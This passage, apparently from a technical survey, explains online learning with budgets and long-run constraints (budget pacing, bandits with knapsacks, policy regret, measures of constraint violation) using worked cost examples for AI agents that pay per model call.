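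Balseiro and Gur's adaptive pacing rule scales down every bid and adjusts the scaling according to how fast the bidder has been spending. *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets* (2026) summarizes their proofs that the rule achieves regret of the best possible order when competing bids are stochastic, and the best possible competitive ratio when they are adversarial. This ratio is the highest value a slot can have divided by the budget per auction. If slots are worth up to $1 and the bidder has $0.50 per auction, the ratio is 2.

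Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2020), in *The Best of Many Worlds*, generalise this to any decision-maker who sees a request's reward and cost before answering it, such as an airline that knows what fare a customer will pay. They compare their algorithm with the best possible sequence of decisions, the benchmark that no rule could match above. In the example with 500 blocks, a learner that could see the value of each call in advance would wait for the good block and get all 20 successes.

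A learner with this extra information still wouldn't know whether to spend on a moderately good offer or wait for a better one. The 5/4 and log T bounds both apply to it, and Balseiro and colleagues confirm that sublinear regret remains impossible. Agents fall between the two models because they can read the task and look up the price per token before making a call, but find out whether the call succeeded only after paying for it.

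How an agent slows its spending also matters. *Dynamic Budget Throttling in Repeated Second-Price Auctions* (2022) compares pacing, in which a buyer lowers its bids, with throttling, in which it sits out some auctions. Pacing does better when competing bids are adversarial, because a buyer who bids low wins only when the price is low. An operator who saves money by skipping tasks at random is throttling, and is as likely to skip good tasks as bad ones.

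### When the environment reacts

The lower bounds of Immorlica and colleagues need only an oblivious adversary, one who fixes everything before the first round.

Adaptive adversaries, such as an attacker or the agent's own growing conversation history, react to what the learner does. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, showed that ordinary regret is misleading in such cases, because it compares the learner with another option on the history that the learner itself produced. Write f_t for the loss in round t, which may depend on every choice up to that point. If the learner chose x_1, x_2 and so on, and the comparison is with always choosing y, the two measures are

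ordinary regret = Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_{t−1}, x_t) − Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_{t−1}, y)
policy regret = Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − Σ f_t(y, …, y)

Suppose an agent can either keep its full conversation history at each step or trim it. The next step costs $1 if the agent keeps the history and $0.20 if it trims it. An agent that always keeps the history pays $1 a step. Its ordinary regret is zero, since trimming at any one step wouldn't have made that same step cheaper. Its policy regret is $0.80 a step, or about $800 over 1,000 steps, since an agent that always trimmed would have paid $0.20 a step. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that against an adaptive adversary ordinary regret "does not admit any natural interpretation".

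Policy regret is the right measure, but it is harder to keep low. Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Any learner must pick some option first with a positive probability p. The adversary can then assign every option a loss of 1 in all later rounds if the learner started with that option, and 0 otherwise. Over T rounds, the learner loses about pT on average, though it would have lost nothing by always choosing any other option. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because all options have the same loss within each round. Similarly, an agent that deletes the only copy of a file in its first step can't recover it through better choices later.

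The outlook is better if losses depend only on the current choice and the last m choices. Arora and colleagues have an ordinary bandit algorithm repeat each choice for a batch of rounds, so that most of the batch reflects that choice alone. For a standard bandit problem, policy regret over T rounds is then of order T^(2/3) instead of the usual √T. With 1,000 rounds, the batches would be about ten rounds long and policy regret would be about 100 instead of 32, ignoring constants.

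Guarantees for budgeted learners cover only part of this problem. In bandits with knapsacks, the benchmark spends its own budget, so the comparison accounts for money the learner wasted earlier. But it takes the rewards and costs as given. Balseiro and colleagues note that their guarantees also hold against an adversary who reacts, as long as the adversary can't see the algorithm's random draws. However, they compare the algorithm with the best response to the requests that actually arrived, and a different strategy might have led to different requests.

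## Putting a price on the remaining budget: 2019 onwards

For the operator with 1,000 tasks and $500, a linear program put the value of a dollar at 0.625 successes. An agent with this number can decide about each task separately. It subtracts 0.625 times the cost from the expected reward of each option and picks the option with the highest result. But the right value depends on future tasks, which the agent hasn't seen. Most pacing methods therefore start with a guess and adjust it according to how fast the agent is spending.

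### A price that follows the spending

Balseiro and colleagues analyse a family of such rules, which they call dual mirror descent. The simplest member works like this:

1. Read the task and estimate the reward r and cost c of each option.
2. Pick the option with the highest r − λc, where λ is the current budget price.
3. If the remaining budget doesn't cover that option, do nothing instead.
4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η·(c − ρ)), where c is the cost of the option picked in step 2.

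The step size η controls how fast the price moves. A task that uses more than the per-round budget ρ raises the price, and one that uses less lowers it.

In the running example, suppose the agent knows both models' costs and success rates, the price starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1. With ρ at $0.50, a $1 call to the strong model raises the price by 0.05, and a $0.20 call to the cheap model lowers it by 0.03.

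| Task | Price before | Cheap: 0.4 − 0.2λ | Strong: 0.9 − λ | Choice | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.900 | strong | 0.05 |
| 13 | 0.60 | 0.280 | 0.300 | strong | 0.65 |
| 14 | 0.65 | 0.270 | 0.250 | cheap | 0.62 |
| 15 | 0.62 | 0.276 | 0.280 | strong | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 0.266 | 0.230 | cheap | 0.64 |
| 17 | 0.64 | 0.272 | 0.260 | cheap | 0.61 |

The agent makes thirteen strong calls in a row, which raise the price to 0.65. After that, its choices repeat every eight tasks, with three strong calls and five cheap ones. Strong calls make up 37.5% of each cycle, the same share as in the linear program's solution.

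The opening run of strong calls has a lasting cost. As long as the price doesn't hit zero, it always equals the step size times the amount by which spending is ahead of schedule:

λ = η · (money spent so far − ρ · tasks so far)

Early overspending is therefore λ/η. After 13 tasks the agent has spent $13 instead of $6.50, and the $6.50 excess matches 0.65/0.1. The agent never makes up the difference, because the price has to stay near 0.625 to keep the mixture right. The money runs out after 988 tasks, with an average of 584.2 successes instead of 587.5.

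A smaller step makes this worse, and a much larger one causes a different problem:

| Step size | Strong calls at the start | Ahead of schedule by then | Money lasts for | Average successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 125 | $62.50 | about 875 tasks | 553 |
| 0.1 | 13 | $6.50 | 988 tasks | 584 |
| 1 | 2 | $1.00 | all 1,000 | 587 |
| 5 | 1 | $0.50 | all 1,000, but the agent skips half | 450 |

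With a step size of 5, one strong call raises the price to 2.5. At that price even a cheap call isn't worth its cost, so the agent skips the next task. The price then falls back to 0 and the cycle repeats.

A step size of 1 looks ideal here only because the tasks are identical. In the earlier version, where half the tasks are visibly hard and the cheap model can solve only the easy ones, the right price is 0.9. At that price, the agent gives every easy task to the cheap model and is indifferent between making a strong call and skipping on hard tasks. With small steps, the price settles at 0.9 and the agent skips about a fifth of the hard tasks, even though it is never told how many there are. With a step size of 1, three easy tasks in a row push the price from 0.9 down to 0, and the agent then wastes a strong call on a fourth easy task.

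Balseiro and colleagues' regret bound contains both effects. For the running example it comes to

regret ≤ 2 + 1.125·η·T + 2/η

The middle term is the loss from overreacting and the last is the loss from adjusting slowly. The best step size is proportional to 1/√T, which gives a regret of order √T. For 1,000 tasks, the step is about 0.04 and the loss is at most 97 successes. For a million tasks and $500,000, the step is about 0.0013 and the loss is at most 3,002, or 0.5%. The guarantee also covers rewards and costs that are random once the agent has chosen, so the agent needs good estimates of the averages but doesn't have to predict individual failures.

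They also prove that the money can't run out very early. Once the price exceeds 2 in the example, no option that costs more than $0.50 is worth choosing, because the reward is at most 1. The price and the overspending therefore stop rising. For a step size of 0.1, the theorem guarantees that if the money runs out, at most 62 tasks remain. Because this holds for every possible sequence of tasks, it is more useful to a cautious operator than a bound on average regret.

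### A game between a chooser and a price-setter

The rule above needs estimates of the success rates. Immorlica and colleagues removed this requirement with LagrangeBwK, an algorithm for stable conditions that treats the problem as a repeated game. One player, the chooser, picks an option. The other, the price-setter, picks a resource. If the option earns r and uses c of that resource, the chooser receives

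r + 1 − (T/B)·c

and the price-setter pays the same amount. Every option uses B/T of the time resource, so the payoff for time is simply r. The running example gives this table of average payoffs:

| Chooser's option | Price-setter picks time | Price-setter picks money |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | 0 | 1 |
| Cheap model | 0.4 | 1 |
| Strong model | 0.9 | −0.1 |

If the chooser always calls the strong model, the price-setter picks money and the chooser loses 0.1 a round. If the chooser always calls the cheap model, the price-setter picks time and the chooser earns only 0.4. The chooser does best by calling the strong model 37.5% of the time, which earns 0.5875 whichever resource the price-setter picks, matching the earlier figure of 587.5 successes per 1,000 tasks. The price-setter does best by picking money 31.25% of the time. Multiplying that share by T/B = 2 gives the budget price, 0.625.

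Each player runs a standard low-regret learning algorithm. When two such algorithms play each other, their average choices approach the best mixtures for both sides, so neither player has to work out those mixtures itself. The chooser needs a bandit algorithm, but the price-setter can use one that relies on full feedback, because the agent can see how much of every resource a call used. An operator can replace either algorithm with another, such as one designed for a very large number of options.

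For K options and d resources, LagrangeBwK has regret of order (T/B)·√(TK·log(dT)), which is close to the best possible if the budget grows in proportion to T. With the hidden constant set to 1 and a 5% chance of failure, this bound allows a loss of up to 357 successes out of 587.5 for 1,000 tasks and about 14,500 out of 587,500 for a million. The bounds for an agent that already knows the success rates were 97 and 3,002. Good estimates from earlier jobs would probably help a small operator more than a better pacing algorithm.

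### One algorithm for stable and hostile conditions

In adversarial conditions, Immorlica and colleagues' algorithm relied on a guess of how much there was to earn. *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* keeps the two players but doesn't need the guess. Its price-setter chooses prices directly, up to a total of 1/ρ, instead of picking one resource at a time. When the budget grows in proportion to T, the algorithm has regret of order √T in stochastic conditions and a competitive ratio of 1/ρ in adversarial ones, without advance knowledge of which conditions apply.

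The ratio comes from comparing the chooser with a simple strategy. In each round, the strategy picks the option with the highest total reward with probability ρ, and otherwise does nothing. No call costs more than 1, so average spending per round is at most ρ, however the costs change. The strategy earns a share ρ of what that option would have earned with unlimited money, and therefore at least a share ρ of the benchmark. The chooser has low regret, so it does nearly as well as this strategy once the charges for spending are included.

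Before lower-order losses, the guarantee is half the benchmark at ρ = 0.5 and 1% of it at ρ = 0.01, such as $10 for 1,000 tasks that cost up to $1 each. The lower-order losses grow with 1/ρ². With constants of 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem guarantees nothing for 1,000 tasks at ρ = 0.5, and about 48% of the benchmark for a million tasks. At ρ = 0.01, with the success rates of the running example, the guarantee would rise above zero only after about 25 trillion tasks.

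For small budgets, the older guessing method can have the better ratio. Its ratio is roughly ln T, or about 14 for a million tasks, whereas 1/ρ is 100 at ρ = 0.01. Ignoring lower-order losses, the older guarantee for a million tasks is stronger whenever ρ is below about 0.07.

Steady pacing can do poorly in the spend-or-save dilemma, where the last 500 tasks are either all easy or all impossible. Under the price rule with a step size of 0.1, the price settles at 0.5 and the agent spends $255 on the first 500 tasks. If the rest are easy, it averages 372.5 successes, against 375 for the benchmark. If they are impossible, it averages 127.5 against 250, a ratio of 1.96. Spending $400 early would have kept the ratio to 1.25 in both cases. The price rule comes close to its worst-case ratio of 2 because it spends at an even pace and does not hedge against the remaining tasks being impossible.

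### Conditions between the two extremes

Few operators face either perfectly stable conditions or an opponent who controls everything. Balseiro and colleagues show that the price rule also works in several intermediate cases:

- If an adversary can alter r of the requests and the rest are stochastic, regret is of order √T or r, whichever is larger.
- If requests depend on recent ones but the dependence fades quickly, regret is of order √T·log T.
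- If requests follow a repeating cycle of q rounds, such as a day, regret is of order √(qT) when the operator sets the step size to suit the cycle, and q√T otherwise.

They also prove that every algorithm must lose an amount proportional to the corruption. This loss can be large even if conditions change only once, as in the spend-or-save dilemma. With bandit feedback, the loss per altered round can be larger. The bound in *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees* adds as much as 3 + 3/ρ for each altered round, or 9 successes at ρ = 0.5.

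Fikioris and Tardos (2023), in *Approximately Stationary Bandits with Knapsacks*, instead limit how far each option's average reward and cost can vary. Let σ_r be a number such that no option's average reward ever falls below σ_r times its highest value, and define σ_c in the same way for costs. A simplified version of the same two-player algorithm then guarantees, apart from lower-order losses, at least this share of the benchmark:

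ρ + σ_r · max(0, σ_c − ρ)

If rewards and costs never fall more than 20% below their highest levels, both numbers are 0.8. The guaranteed share is then 74% at ρ = 0.5 and 64% at ρ = 0.01, where the adversarial guarantee was 1%. The algorithm doesn't need the two numbers as input. The result also holds against an adversary who reacts to the agent, provided the adversary stays within the limits. For small budgets, Fikioris and Tardos prove that no algorithm can guarantee much more than σ_r·σ_c, which is also 64% here.

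This is probably the most encouraging result for agents with little money, but its strict condition applies to every option in every round. With the easy and hard tasks above, a randomly mixed queue meets it, because the cheap model's average success rate is 40% throughout. A queue with all the hard tasks at the end makes σ_r zero, so the guarantee falls back to ρ.

### Pacing in advertising auctions

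Advertising platforms use price-based pacing on a very large scale. One attraction is speed, since updating a price takes one line of arithmetic. *Dual Mirror Descent for Online Allocation Problems* points out that these platforms have to make huge numbers of decisions within milliseconds, which leaves no time to solve a large optimisation problem for each.

*A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (Chen, 2025) describes practitioners' versions of the textbook rule, including ones that update the price once per batch of requests and set a separate spending target for every 15 minutes. It also covers ways to choose a campaign's opening bid, such as replaying past auctions or averaging the bids on which earlier campaigns settled. In the running example, starting the price at 0.625 would avoid nearly all the early overspending.

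Many platforms use PID controllers, which engineers developed for machinery. A PID controller reacts to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. The simple price rule is a special case that uses only the accumulated error, since λ is total overspending times the step size. Chen also covers model predictive control, which forecasts how spending will respond to a bid and revises the bid as new data comes in. The guide mostly describes what engineers use and leaves out regret analysis, which theorists use to prove performance guarantees.

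Advertisers often add a second condition to their budget, such as spending at most $5 per sale as well as at most $1,000 in total. *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine a budget with a minimum return on spending (ROS). The budget is a hard limit, while the return condition is usually a soft one. Different business units or companies often run the controllers for the two conditions, so it is convenient to keep the controllers separate.

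| Design | How it sets the bid | Regret | Violation of the return condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | One formula uses both prices | order √T | order √T |
| Minimum | Two controllers each propose a bid, and the lower one counts | order √T | order √T |
| Sequential | The return controller sets a bid, then the budget controller lowers it | at least one of the two can grow in proportion to T | see left |

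The sequential design can be unstable because each controller reacts to results that the other has altered. In simulations based on a large platform's auction data, the minimum design performed almost as well as the joint one, while the sequential design had to violate the return condition by far more to deliver similar value. These theorems assume stochastic conditions and a single bidder, so they don't cover competitors who adjust their pacing in response.

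Scaling down every bid works well in second-price auctions, but the method doesn't apply to first-price auctions, where winners pay what they bid. Google announced in 2019 that its Ad Manager exchange would move to first-price auctions. *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees* handles this format by having a learning algorithm choose the bids while the price-setter controls the budget.

### Budgets that refill

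*Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* adapts the two-player method to budgets that refill. Whenever any resource falls below the most that one round can use, the agent does nothing until it has enough again, and both players' learning algorithms pause.

Let β be the amount that each budget regains in a round when the agent does nothing. The guaranteed share of the benchmark in adversarial conditions is then

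(ρ + β)/(1 + β)

Without refilling, the share is ρ, as before. If ρ is 0.01 and an idle round restores a tenth of what the largest call needs, the share rises from 1% to 10%. This is because an agent that picks the best option 10% of the time and idles otherwise uses, on average, at most 0.1 per round on calls and regains 0.09 from idling, so its net use is at most 0.01. In stochastic conditions, regret is again of order √T.

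The price-setter has to be more flexible than before. The price should be high while the agent is using up its allowance, then fall quickly once the agent has plenty left again. An algorithm that does well only on average over the whole job may react too slowly, so the method uses one with low regret over every interval of rounds, a property called weak adaptivity.

Rate limits on model calls resemble this setting but don't fit it exactly. The adversarial theorem requires every idle round to restore at least β, but an idle round restores nothing once the token allowance is full. The guarantee is therefore more reliable for an agent that is usually short of tokens than for one with long quiet periods.

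### A hard budget alongside other requirements

An operator may want the agent to stay within budget and also meet a requirement that only has to hold overall, such as a minimum return on investment or a standard of fairness. In *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints*, Chiefari, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) give every requirement its own price, update all the prices by the same rule and stop all spending shortly before any budget runs out. The agent never exceeds a budget. Over T rounds, it violates each of the other requirements by a total of at most order √T, so the average violation per round shrinks to zero as T grows. As in Balseiro and colleagues' model, the agent sees the reward, cost and effect on each requirement before it chooses.

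Extra requirements are harder to handle than budgets because doing nothing no longer solves everything. Skipping a task saves money, but it doesn't make up for a return on investment that is already too low. Prices can also work against each other. Suppose there are two requirements, both with a price of 20, and two options that each earn a reward of 1. The safe option satisfies both requirements with 0.1 to spare, and the other breaks requirement A by 0.15 but satisfies B with 1 to spare. Their scores are

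safe option: 1 + 20 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.1 = 5
other option: 1 − 20 × 0.15 + 20 × 1 = 18

The rule picks the option that breaks A, even though A's price is already high. Chiefari and colleagues show that this can't continue for long, because each such choice raises A's price and lowers B's until the rule no longer favors that option. Their proof relies on the simple additive update, which is weakly adaptive. Some other versions of mirror descent lack this property and can let early successes offset later violations.

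In stochastic conditions, regret is of order √T. In adversarial conditions, the agent is guaranteed a share s/(1 + s) of the reward from the best possible sequence of decisions, where s is the margin by which it could satisfy every requirement in every round if it put safety first. A margin of 0.1 gives about 9%. If the only requirement is a budget with ρ = 0.5, the margin is also 0.5 and the guaranteed share is a third, whereas methods designed for budgets alone guarantee a half.

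The agent doesn't need to know the margin, but the bound on violations depends on it and has very large constants. For two constraints in total, a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound exceeds the largest possible violation unless there are more than 100 billion rounds. An operator who adopts the method today can rely on the hard budget, but would have to test how well the agent meets the other requirements.

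## Limits that may be exceeded for a time: 2009 to 2026

Many limits on an agent don't have to hold at every moment. An operator who wants calls to cost $0.50 on average can accept a higher average in the morning if later calls cost enough less to make up for it. A second line of research covers these soft limits. Researchers judge the learner on both regret and constraint violation, and want both totals to grow sublinearly over time.

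Dropping the hard stop also changes the benchmark. In the spend-or-save dilemma, the best fixed distribution could call the model on every task and stop when the $500 ran out. Under a soft limit, it has to keep the same odds for all 1,000 tasks and spend no more than $500 in total, so it can call the model on only half of them. It averages 125 successes if the later tasks are impossible and 375 if they are easy, and an agent that also calls the model half the time matches it in both cases. The dilemma therefore disappears when only the rewards change, but a similar one appears when the costs change.

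### A limit that holds only in total

In another invented case, an operator wants an agent's calls to take at most 10 seconds on average. Every call succeeds, and skipped tasks don't count towards the average. Calls take 11 seconds on the first 500 tasks. On the last 500, they take either 9 seconds or 11, and the agent can't tell which in advance.

If the later calls take 9 seconds, an agent that calls on every task averages exactly ten seconds and gets 1,000 successes. If they take 11 seconds, any mixture that includes calls exceeds the limit, so the benchmark makes none. An agent that calls on a share a of the first 500 tasks falls at least 500(1 − a) successes short in the first case and exceeds the limit by at least 500a seconds in the second. The shortfall and the excess add up to at least 500, and they grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

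Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that the problem remains even if the learner can always make up lost ground. In their game, the opponent makes each round cheap or expensive while the learner chooses whether to spend or hold back:

| Learner's choice | Cheap round | Expensive round |
|---|---|---|
| Spend | earns 1, ends 1 under the limit | earns 1, ends 1 over the limit |
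| Hold back | earns 0, ends 1 under the limit | loses 1, ends 1 under the limit |

The opponent keeps rounds expensive until the learner has spent in at most three quarters of all rounds so far. It then makes an equal number of rounds cheap and starts again. If the learner's share of rounds with spending never drops to three quarters, it exceeds the limit by more than half a unit per round on average, so its total violation grows linearly with the number of rounds.

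If it does drop, half of all rounds have been cheap and half expensive by the end of the cheap stretch. Always spending would have met the limit exactly and earned 1 per round. The learner has spent in at most 7/8 of the rounds, because the cheap stretch makes up at most half of them, and has earned at most 7/8 per round. Neely and Yu (2017) explain in *Online Convex Optimization with Time-Varying Constraints* that decisions that are near-optimal at time T lead to large violations at time 2T, and that preventing those violations requires decisions that are far from optimal at time T.

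Mannor and colleagues also showed that a learner in this game can guarantee an average reward of 1 − q while meeting the limit in the long run, where q is the share of rounds that are expensive. When half the rounds are expensive, that is 0.5 per round, compared with 1 for the benchmark. No strategy can guarantee more when there is a single constraint.

### Benchmarks that obey every round

The first repair kept the constraint fixed and known. A learner could then obey it in every round by moving each choice back to the nearest permitted one, but this can take a lot of computation when the constraint is complicated. Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2012) avoided most of this computation by allowing temporary violations and penalizing them, with a penalty that rises after each violation, as explained in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints* (Yuan and Lamperski, 2018). Over T rounds,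 their regret is of order √T and their violation of order T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, these are 100 and 1,000 for 10,000 rounds. For fixed constraints, Yi, Li and colleagues (2021) later reduced the violation to order T^(1/4), or 10, with the same order of regret, in *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization*.

When constraints change between rounds, most researchers weaken the benchmark by requiring it to be a single choice that satisfies the constraint in every round. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) traces this approach back to the 2009 result. Against this benchmark, Neely and Yu achieve regret and constraint violation of order √T.

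In the delay example, this benchmark can't make any calls, because calls on the first 500 tasks always take too long, so it is easy to have no regret against it. A single round can also make the benchmark much worse. In the running example with a cheap and a strong model, suppose the strong model costs $2 on one of the 1,000 tasks. To average at most $0.50 on that task too, a mixture can use the strong model only 16.7% of the time, which lowers the benchmark from 587.5 successes to 483. An agent could have sublinear regret against this lower benchmark and still do much worse than the original mixture.

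*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) uses a benchmark between the two extremes, which must meet the limit over every stretch of K rounds. Setting K to 1 gives the every-round benchmark, and setting it to T gives the one from 2009. If slow and fast calls alternated in the delay example, always calling would meet the limit over every two rounds, so K = 2 would be enough to allow it.

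Neely and Yu also assume strict feasibility, or Slater's condition. If g_t(x) is the amount by which choice x exceeds the limit in round t, some choice s must satisfy

g_t(s) ≤ −η in every round t, for some η > 0

The number η is the slack in the limit, which exists whenever the agent can do nothing at no cost. With an allowance of $0.50 per task, skipping gives a slack of $0.50, so an agent that is $20 over can return to the limit by skipping 40 tasks. With a slack of one cent, it would have to skip 2,000. Bounds that rely on Slater's condition usually grow as η shrinks, which can make them very loose. The delay limit has no slack while calls are slow, because skipping a task leaves the average unchanged.

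### Ways to measure a breach

The net measure of violation, in which cheap rounds offset expensive ones, can hide a large breach. Four agents with an allowance of $2 per round show how:

| Spending in four rounds | Over or under the allowance | Net | Positive part | Squared | Worst stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0, $5, $1, $2 | −2, +3, −1, 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| $1, $3, $1, $3 | −1, +1, −1, +1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
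| $3, $3, $1, $1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $2.50 each time | +0.5 each time | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The first agent spent two and a half times its allowance in one round, but its net violation is zero because it underspent in other rounds. The positive-part measure counts only the overspending. Yuan and Lamperski square each excess before adding, so one large breach counts more than several small ones with the same total. But squaring also shrinks any excess below 1, so the last agent has the lowest squared score even though it is the only one to exceed the total. A bound of order √T on the sum of squares implies a bound of only order T^(3/4) on the sum of positive parts.

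The last column gives the largest total excess over any run of consecutive rounds. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) calls this "budget violation" and shows that it equals the reserve an operator would need if the reserve started full, overspending drew it down, and underspending refilled it up to its original size. The second agent needs a reserve of $1 and the third needs $2, although both spend the same total.

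Yi and colleagues point out that the net measure suits only constraints that are cumulative by nature. Slater's condition can't help with the positive-part measure, because it requires a point where the constraint function is strictly below zero, and max(0, g) is never negative.

### A penalty that grows exponentially

Sinha and Vaze (2024), in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, were the first to achieve regret of order √T and positive-part violation of order √T·log T when constraints change arbitrarily, without Slater's condition. Their benchmark obeys the constraint in every round. Their setting is online convex optimisation, in which the learner picks a number or a list of numbers, such as the share of tasks that go to a strong model, and losses and constraints are convex functions of that choice. In outline, the algorithm works like this:

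1. Choose x_t, then see the loss function f_t and the constraint function g_t.
2. If x_t exceeded the limit, add the excess to a running total Q. Underspending doesn't reduce Q.
3. Combine the two goals into one function, f_t(x) + w·max(0, g_t(x)), with the weight w = λ·e^(λQ) and λ = 1/(2√T).
4. Move x a small step in the direction that lowers this function fastest. If that takes x outside the permitted range, use the nearest permitted value.

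Before these steps, the algorithm divides both functions by 2GD, where D is the greatest distance between two choices and G is the steepest slope of any of the functions. If x is the share of tasks on which the agent makes a $1 call, D is 1 and G is $1.

The proof needs one main inequality. A standard method for taking the steps in step 4 has low regret on the combined function, and from this Sinha and Vaze derive, in the rescaled units,

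e^(λQ) − 1 + regret ≤ ½·e^(λQ) + √T

The exponential on the left is bigger than the one on the right, so regret is at most √T + 1. Regret also can't be lower than −T/2, because no learner can beat the benchmark by more than that. This means e^(λQ) can't grow faster than in proportion to T, and taking logarithms limits Q to the order of √T·log T. In the original units, the bounds are

regret ≤ 2GD·(√T + 1)
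violation ≤ 4GD·√T·ln(2(1 + 2T))

For 10,000 calls with GD = $1, this allows a violation of $4,239, much more than one might expect from √T = 100. The violation can be this large because the weight starts at 0.005 and reaches 1 only after about $2,100 of overspending. At a weight of 1, a dollar of overspending counts as much as one lost success.

After each round, the algorithm also needs information on how the loss and the cost would have changed with a slightly different choice. Most agents get only bandit feedback, which doesn't include this, and Sinha and Vaze leave that case to future work. They tested the algorithm on 284,807 card transactions, where the constraint was to recognise the 492 frauds, and violation grew more and more slowly. The theorem doesn't cover this test, because the model was a neural network, whose functions aren't convex.

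Sinha and Vaze also prove that neither regret nor violation can always be kept below the order of √T, but their proof applies only when the choice has at least as many dimensions as there are rounds. An operator who divides tasks among a few models has only a few dimensions, so better bounds are possible. Aggarwal reports that Sarkar and Sinha removed the logarithm from the violation bound for a fixed number of dimensions in 2026. *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (2026) gives a violation bound below √T.

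Operators who care more about the limit than about reward can also give up some reward to reduce violations. Sinha and Vaze (2025), in *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, prove that for smooth functions, violation over T rounds can fall to order T^(1−β) if regret may rise to order T^β. With β = 3/4 and 10,000 rounds, violation is about 10 and regret about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

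### Limits that change a little

Most limits on agents are neither fixed nor controlled by an opponent. In *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026) use the stronger benchmark from 2009, which has to meet the limit only in total. They define C as the sum, over all rounds and options, of how far the average constraint values depart from a fixed set of values. With full feedback, regret and positive-part violation are both of order √T + C, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the algorithm doesn't need to know C.

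If one model costs $0.10 more than usual on 100 of 10,000 calls, C is 10 and both bounds are about 110, ignoring constants. If its price rises by $0.10 halfway through and stays there, C is 500 and both bounds are about 600. With bandit feedback, the regret bound increases to √T + C√T, which is about 1,100 for the brief price rise and more than 50,000 for the permanent one. A bound above 50,000 is uninformative for a job with only 10,000 calls.

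For larger changes the learner can still aim for a fraction of the benchmark. The fraction is the same as in Chiefari and colleagues' guarantee, and a simple mixture shows where it comes from. Suppose a safe strategy stays below the limit by at least s in every round, and the best strategy exceeds it by at most 1. Playing the best strategy with probability p and the safe one otherwise keeps within the limit, on average, as long as

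p·1 − (1 − p)·s ≤ 0, which means p ≤ s/(1 + s)

Methods designed only for budgets can give stronger guarantees because a $1 call exceeds an allowance of $0.50 by only $0.50.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization*, study limits that change in patterns, such as slow drift, daily cycles or a few sudden switches. Their algorithm detects the pattern as it runs and adjusts how fast its penalty reacts. In tests that included electricity scheduling and transformer loads, it cut violation by up to 53% on real data compared with methods that ignore such patterns. The theoretical gain is less clear. With K switches, their violation bound is of order √(KT), which improves on the older T^(3/4), but they do not compare it with the 2024 result of Sinha and Vaze. They also assume Slater's condition, which Sinha and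 Vaze do not.

In all of these models, a choice affects only the current round. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) makes each round an episode of several steps, in which every action affects the situation at the next step. This is closer to how an agent works through a task. When constraints are stochastic, regret and positive-part violation are of order √T without requiring any slack. The best earlier bound for this problem was the smaller of √T/s² and T^(3/4), where s is the slack, and it covered only the net measure. Ignoring constants, the bound for 10,000 episodes and a slack of 0.1 falls from 1,000 to 100. However, the algorithm keeps a separate count for every combination of situation and action, which would be impractical for an agent whose situation is a long conversation that rarely repeats.

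### When the meter only estimates

All the bounds so far assume that the learner sees exactly how much it has overspent, but an agent may have only an estimate until the bill arrives. Aggarwal studies a learner whose readings of the constraint contain random errors that average zero, and finds that with such errors, whether the problem can be solved at all depends on the choice of measure.

Suppose the allowance is $0.50 per call and the meter shows $0.40 and $0.60 equally often. These readings could mean that every call costs exactly $0.50 and the meter is off by ten cents each time, or that the meter is exact and the cost varies. Over 10,000 calls, the positive-part violation is zero in the first case and about $500 in the second. An agent that can't tell which case it is in would lose reward unnecessarily in the first if it were cautious, and would keep exceeding the limit in the second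 if it were bold. Aggarwal uses this ambiguity to prove that no algorithm can keep both regret and positive-part violation sublinear without knowing how the errors are distributed. Even when the errors are normally distributed and their size is known, no algorithm can keep both to order T^0.99 or any other power of T below 1.

Adding up only the positive readings doesn't help, because it counts errors as overspending. If every call costs exactly $0.50 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of ten cents, the positive readings add up to about four cents per call, or $400 over 10,000 calls.

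Budget violation is easier to control because positive and negative errors mostly cancel over a long run. Aggarwal's algorithm, LEDGER, keeps a running balance of measured overspending, resets it to zero whenever it goes negative, and gives the constraint a weight that grows exponentially with the balance. It also cuts off extreme readings so that a single bad one can't dominate. Its regret is of order √T and its budget violation is of order √(T·log T). The logarithmic factor comes from noise, and no algorithm with regret of order √T can avoid it when the errors are normally distributed.

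When a meter's errors don't average out to zero, the total error grows in proportion to the number of calls. A meter that reads one cent too low on every call misses $100 of spending over 10,000 calls. Bai and colleagues found that models' predictions of their own token use are systematically too low, so those predictions would make a poor meter.

### What √T means in dollars

For 10,000 calls that cost up to $1 each, a violation of exactly √T would be $100, which is one cent per call or 2% of a $5,000 budget. The proven bounds are much larger with their constants included. The table uses GD = $1 and, for LEDGER, meter errors with a standard deviation of ten cents.

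| Bound on violation | 10,000 calls, $5,000 budget | 1,000,000 calls, $500,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| √T, without constants | $100 | $1,000 |
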